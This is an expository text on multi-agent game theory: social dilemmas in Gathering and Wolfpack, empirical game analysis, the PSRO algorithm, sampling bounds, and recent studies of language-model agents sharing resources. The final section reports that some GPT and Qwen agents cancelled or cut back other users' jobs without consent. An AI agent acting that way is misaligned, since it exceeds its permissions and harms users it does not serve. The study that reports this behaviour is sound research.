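A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game whose estimated table meets the same conditions. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets any. Wolfpack produced all three kinds of dilemma, depending on the radius and the bonus.

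The payoffs in these cells depend on the conditions in which the policies were trained. For example, a peaceful policy trained with plentiful apples also represents cooperation in the tables for scarce apples, even though a peaceful policy trained with scarce apples might earn more there.

### Two games with one kind of table

Leibo and colleagues found that larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Someone who had only the payoff tables would expect much the same behaviour in both games, because both reduce to a prisoner's dilemma under some conditions.

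Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that the harder skill differs between the games. In Gathering, hitting a moving opponent takes aim and timing, whereas collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on the other player. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it requires coordination. A larger network helps an agent learn whichever policy is harder. They argue that subtracting a penalty for learning difficulty from some of the payoffs cannot account for this effect. Even if it could, one would have to train the agents to find out how large the penalty should be.

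Two other changes each had the same effect in both games. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less, probably because they got better at dodging the beam in Gathering and at joining their partner in Wolfpack. Agents with a higher discount factor defected more. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience makes cooperation possible because agents can punish defection later. In Gathering, patience favors aggression because the reward for it comes later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 50 steps away is still worth 0.61, but with 0.9 it is worth only 0.005, so aiming at a rival is hardly worthwhile.

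Leibo and colleagues argue from these results that an ordinary two-by-two game misrepresents real dilemmas. In real dilemmas, cooperation takes time and is a matter of degree. An agent can see what the other is starting to do and respond, although it sees only part of the situation. It also has to learn how to cooperate while learning whether to do so, which may be difficult with a partner that always defects.

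The network experiment gives good support to the point about learning. The evidence on the other points is weaker, because the researchers did not test each feature separately. The table is still useful as a summary of what certain policies earn against each other. The main mistake is using it to predict which policies the agents will learn.

Later work applies the same idea to different games. *SocialJax*, a 2025 evaluation suite, consists of sequential social dilemmas. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses a version of Gathering in which apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. A player can harm the other just by picking too many, so counting beam shots would miss the most important kind of defection.

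### Empirical games

Estimating a table from simulations and then solving it is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the method to studies of automated bidding around 2000. They illustrate it with a series of three auctions among three bidders. A full strategy would give a bid for every valuation and every history of earlier auctions. Their bidders have only three strategies, bidding 30%, 50% or 70% of what each item would add to the value of the items already won.

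They simulated each distinct combination 10,000 times. If all three bidders bid 30%, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder that switches alone to 50% earns 44.2, and one that switches alone to 70% earns 28.9, so all three bidding 30% is an equilibrium. With five bidders, all bidding 30% is not an equilibrium, because each then earns 37.6 and one that switches alone to 50% earns 39.2.

The method avoids the enormous table that complete plans would require by leaving out nearly all of them. Even so, ten agents with ten strategies each have 10 billion strategy profiles. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number choosing each strategy matters, which leaves 92,378 profiles.

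### Adding one policy at a time

Which policies should go into the table? Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the table itself guide the choice. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles or PSRO, works as follows:

1. Start with one policy for each agent, for example one that acts at random.
2. Run the policies against each other and put the average payoffs in a table.
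3. Solve the table, which gives a probability for each policy.
4. For each agent, train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
5. Add the new policies as rows and columns, estimate the missing cells, and return to step 3.

The opponents' policies stay fixed during step 4, so the learner faces an ordinary decision problem instead of Vidal's moving target. If step 3 finds a Nash equilibrium and step 4 finds exact best responses, the method is the older double oracle method. It stops when the best responses are already in the table, and the equilibrium from step 3 is then an equilibrium of the whole game.

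Wellman and colleagues give a game that shows how much the choice of the next policy matters. It is symmetric, so the table needs to show only the payoff of the agent choosing the row:

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 | Other plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Policy 2** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Policy 3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Policy 4** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

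Suppose both agents start with policy 1. The best response is policy 4, which earns a payoff of 4. In the table with policies 1 and 4, policy 4 is dominant, and no other policy does better against it, so the algorithm stops after adding one policy.

Adding the policies in numerical order would seem at first to make the solution worse. With only policy 1 in the table, an agent could gain 3 by switching to policy 4. With policies 1 and 2, the solution is for both agents to play policy 2, and the possible gain from switching rises to 4. With the first three policies, the possible gain is 5, and it falls to zero only when policy 4 is added.

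Adding only best responses does not always save work. In rock-paper-scissors, two agents that start with rock each add paper, and the solution of the two-policy table is for both to play paper. Scissors beats paper, so the algorithm must include all three policies before it reaches the equilibrium.

Lanctot and colleagues also warned that training only against the current equilibrium can produce narrow policies, so they gave every policy in the table at least a small probability of being the opponent. According to Wellman and colleagues, researchers have since proposed many other rules for choosing training opponents, and nobody knows which is best for a given game. One rule is to train against the mixture from which agents could gain least by switching to any policy in the full game. This guarantees that the solutions never get worse, but it takes a lot of computation, and other rules sometimes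 do better in experiments. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has language models write the policies as program code, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes the game simulations from the algorithm.

### A policy that nobody trained

A missing row can change the whole game. Take a long encounter in which agents can be peaceful or aggressive, with average payoffs that form a prisoner's dilemma. Now add a retaliator, which is peaceful until the other agent has been aggressive for a tenth of the encounter and is aggressive from then on:

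| | Peaceful | Aggressive | Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| **Aggressive** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.4, 0.9 |
| **Retaliator** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 | 3, 3 |

An aggressive agent that meets a retaliator earns 5 for a tenth of the time and 1 for the rest, or 1.4 on average. Two retaliators earn 3 each, and neither gains by switching, so peace is now an equilibrium outcome, which a table with only the first two policies would not show.

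PSRO would not find the retaliator either. If it starts with the peaceful policy, the best response is the aggressive one. Aggression is also the best response to any mixture of the two, since it earns 5 rather than 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 rather than 0.9 against an aggressive one. The algorithm therefore stops at mutual aggression, which is an equilibrium of the full game, but a poor one. Wellman and colleagues mention that training new policies for goals other than their own payoff could steer the search towards better equilibria.

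The table can include the retaliator, which changes its behaviour mid-encounter, because the change is part of its policy. But the table has no cell for an agent whose owner installs a new policy halfway through. The table's averages also don't show whether following its policy would still be in an agent's interest at step 500, which is the question Selten raised about the incumbent's threat. To answer it, we need simulations that start from step 500. Most empirical games don't have a tree structure that represents such starting points, though some recent ones do.

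A cell's value can also depend on whether the two policies trained together. Lanctot and colleagues tested this in laser tag, where players score by hitting each other. On the smallest map, independent learners earned 30.4 on average with the partner they had trained with and 20.0 with a partner from another run of the same experiment, a loss of 34%. On the largest map, the loss was 72%. A faster approximation of PSRO cut these losses to about 6% and 15%. In a version of Gathering without hits, independent learners lost almost nothing, because each could collect apples regardless of what the other did.

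### How many runs are enough

Every cell is an average over a limited number of runs, so the table may have equilibria that the real game lacks. If each payoff is within ε of its true value, an agent can gain at most 2ε by deviating from an equilibrium of the estimated table. Let c be the range of possible payoffs, k the number of payoffs in the table and δ the acceptable chance of failure. Enough runs per cell to guarantee an error of at most ε everywhere are then

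m ≥ c² ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

For a two-by-two table with payoffs between 0 and 10, a maximum error of 0.5 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, this gives 1,154 runs per cell. A ten-by-ten table needs 1,798 runs per cell and has 25 times as many cells. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs. One supply-chain game that Wellman and colleagues describe took seven processor hours per run, so 1,154 runs would take 11 months on one processor.

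Such guarantees are often far too cautious. In a small auction with 20 runs per cell, the bound allowed errors of about 5.6, yet an agent could gain only 0.01 by deviating from the estimated equilibrium. Analysts can get a more realistic figure by resampling their existing runs. They make a new table from each sample and calculate how much an agent could gain in that table by deviating from the original equilibrium. In the auction, this gain averaged 0.24.

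More simulation runs cannot correct for missing policies or an inaccurate simulator. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that little theory connects the solution of a restricted table to the full game, so confidence in that solution comes mostly from experiments.

### Language models that share two servers

Recent experiments with language models let us compare a small payoff table with what agents did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to run on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. Server B could run two jobs per round. Server A could run six after recovering from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down.

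In one test, nine agents remained for the last round, and all of them saw a record of a successful job on A. The last round is a one-shot game. If m agents choose A and b choose B, they complete min(m, 6) + min(b, 2) jobs. In every equilibrium without randomness, seven agents choose A and two choose B, and they complete eight jobs. In the equilibrium where all agents use the same mixed strategy, each chooses B about 19% of the time, and they complete 7.3 jobs on average.

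The agents did worse than either prediction. In all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that knew the recovery would last, all nine agents chose A. Only six of the nine jobs in each group finished, and B went unused. Any one agent could have raised its chance of success from two thirds to certainty by switching to B. The agents all made the same choice because they had the same instructions, like the two robots with the same program that must take different doors.

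In another test, Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents numbers without saying what they were for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same one, although the share of agents choosing each server was about the same in both cases. For example, if agents choose B two ninths of the time, a group completes 5.1 jobs on average when all its members choose the same server as one another every time, and eight when exactly two of them choose B every time.

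The layout of the status report also affected what agents chose. When no one had yet tried the recovered server, A, 1.4% of Haiku agents tried it after reading a compact report and 99.3% did after reading a longer one with the same capacity figures. All of them knew that A might have recovered. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so no payoff table could have predicted the difference.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

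Earlier tests of language models on shared resources, such as GovSim (2024) and DPBench (2026), mostly scored the payoffs of a game. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured results for users instead. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all the users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could send messages:

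| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| **Queue for software changes** | Value of changes released in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| **Clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls** | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

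In a fourth setting, group orders and bookings, coordinators honoured one user's special request about twice as often as teams did.

A small table would have predicted little of this beyond the risk of conflict. If the computing budget is modelled as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent either holds back or takes as much as it can, the prediction is overuse. Agents did waste part of the budget on work they never finished. But in teams of 16, only 10% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents and 25% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents ever acted, compared with 66% and 82% in teams of four. An agent that does nothing gets none of its user's jobs done, so it is not following a dominant strategy. The payoffs also do not explain differences between models. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, and Opus 5 never did.

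Several remedies worked without changing the payoffs. In the software queue, teams reached 97% when a lead and all the agents knew the release manager's priorities and the lead told them which change to drop. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In principle, a single controller can always do at least as well as separate agents because it can copy what they would do, but a real coordinator may not find the best plan. More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when they could not send direct messages, though they still shared the patients' notes.

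Group orders failed largely because of timing. In at least 94% of the episodes in which a team placed an order, the ordering agent had been sent the special request, but it had the request in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. One could estimate a payoff table with "order at once" and "read messages first" as its rows, but one would first have to discover that this was the choice that mattered.
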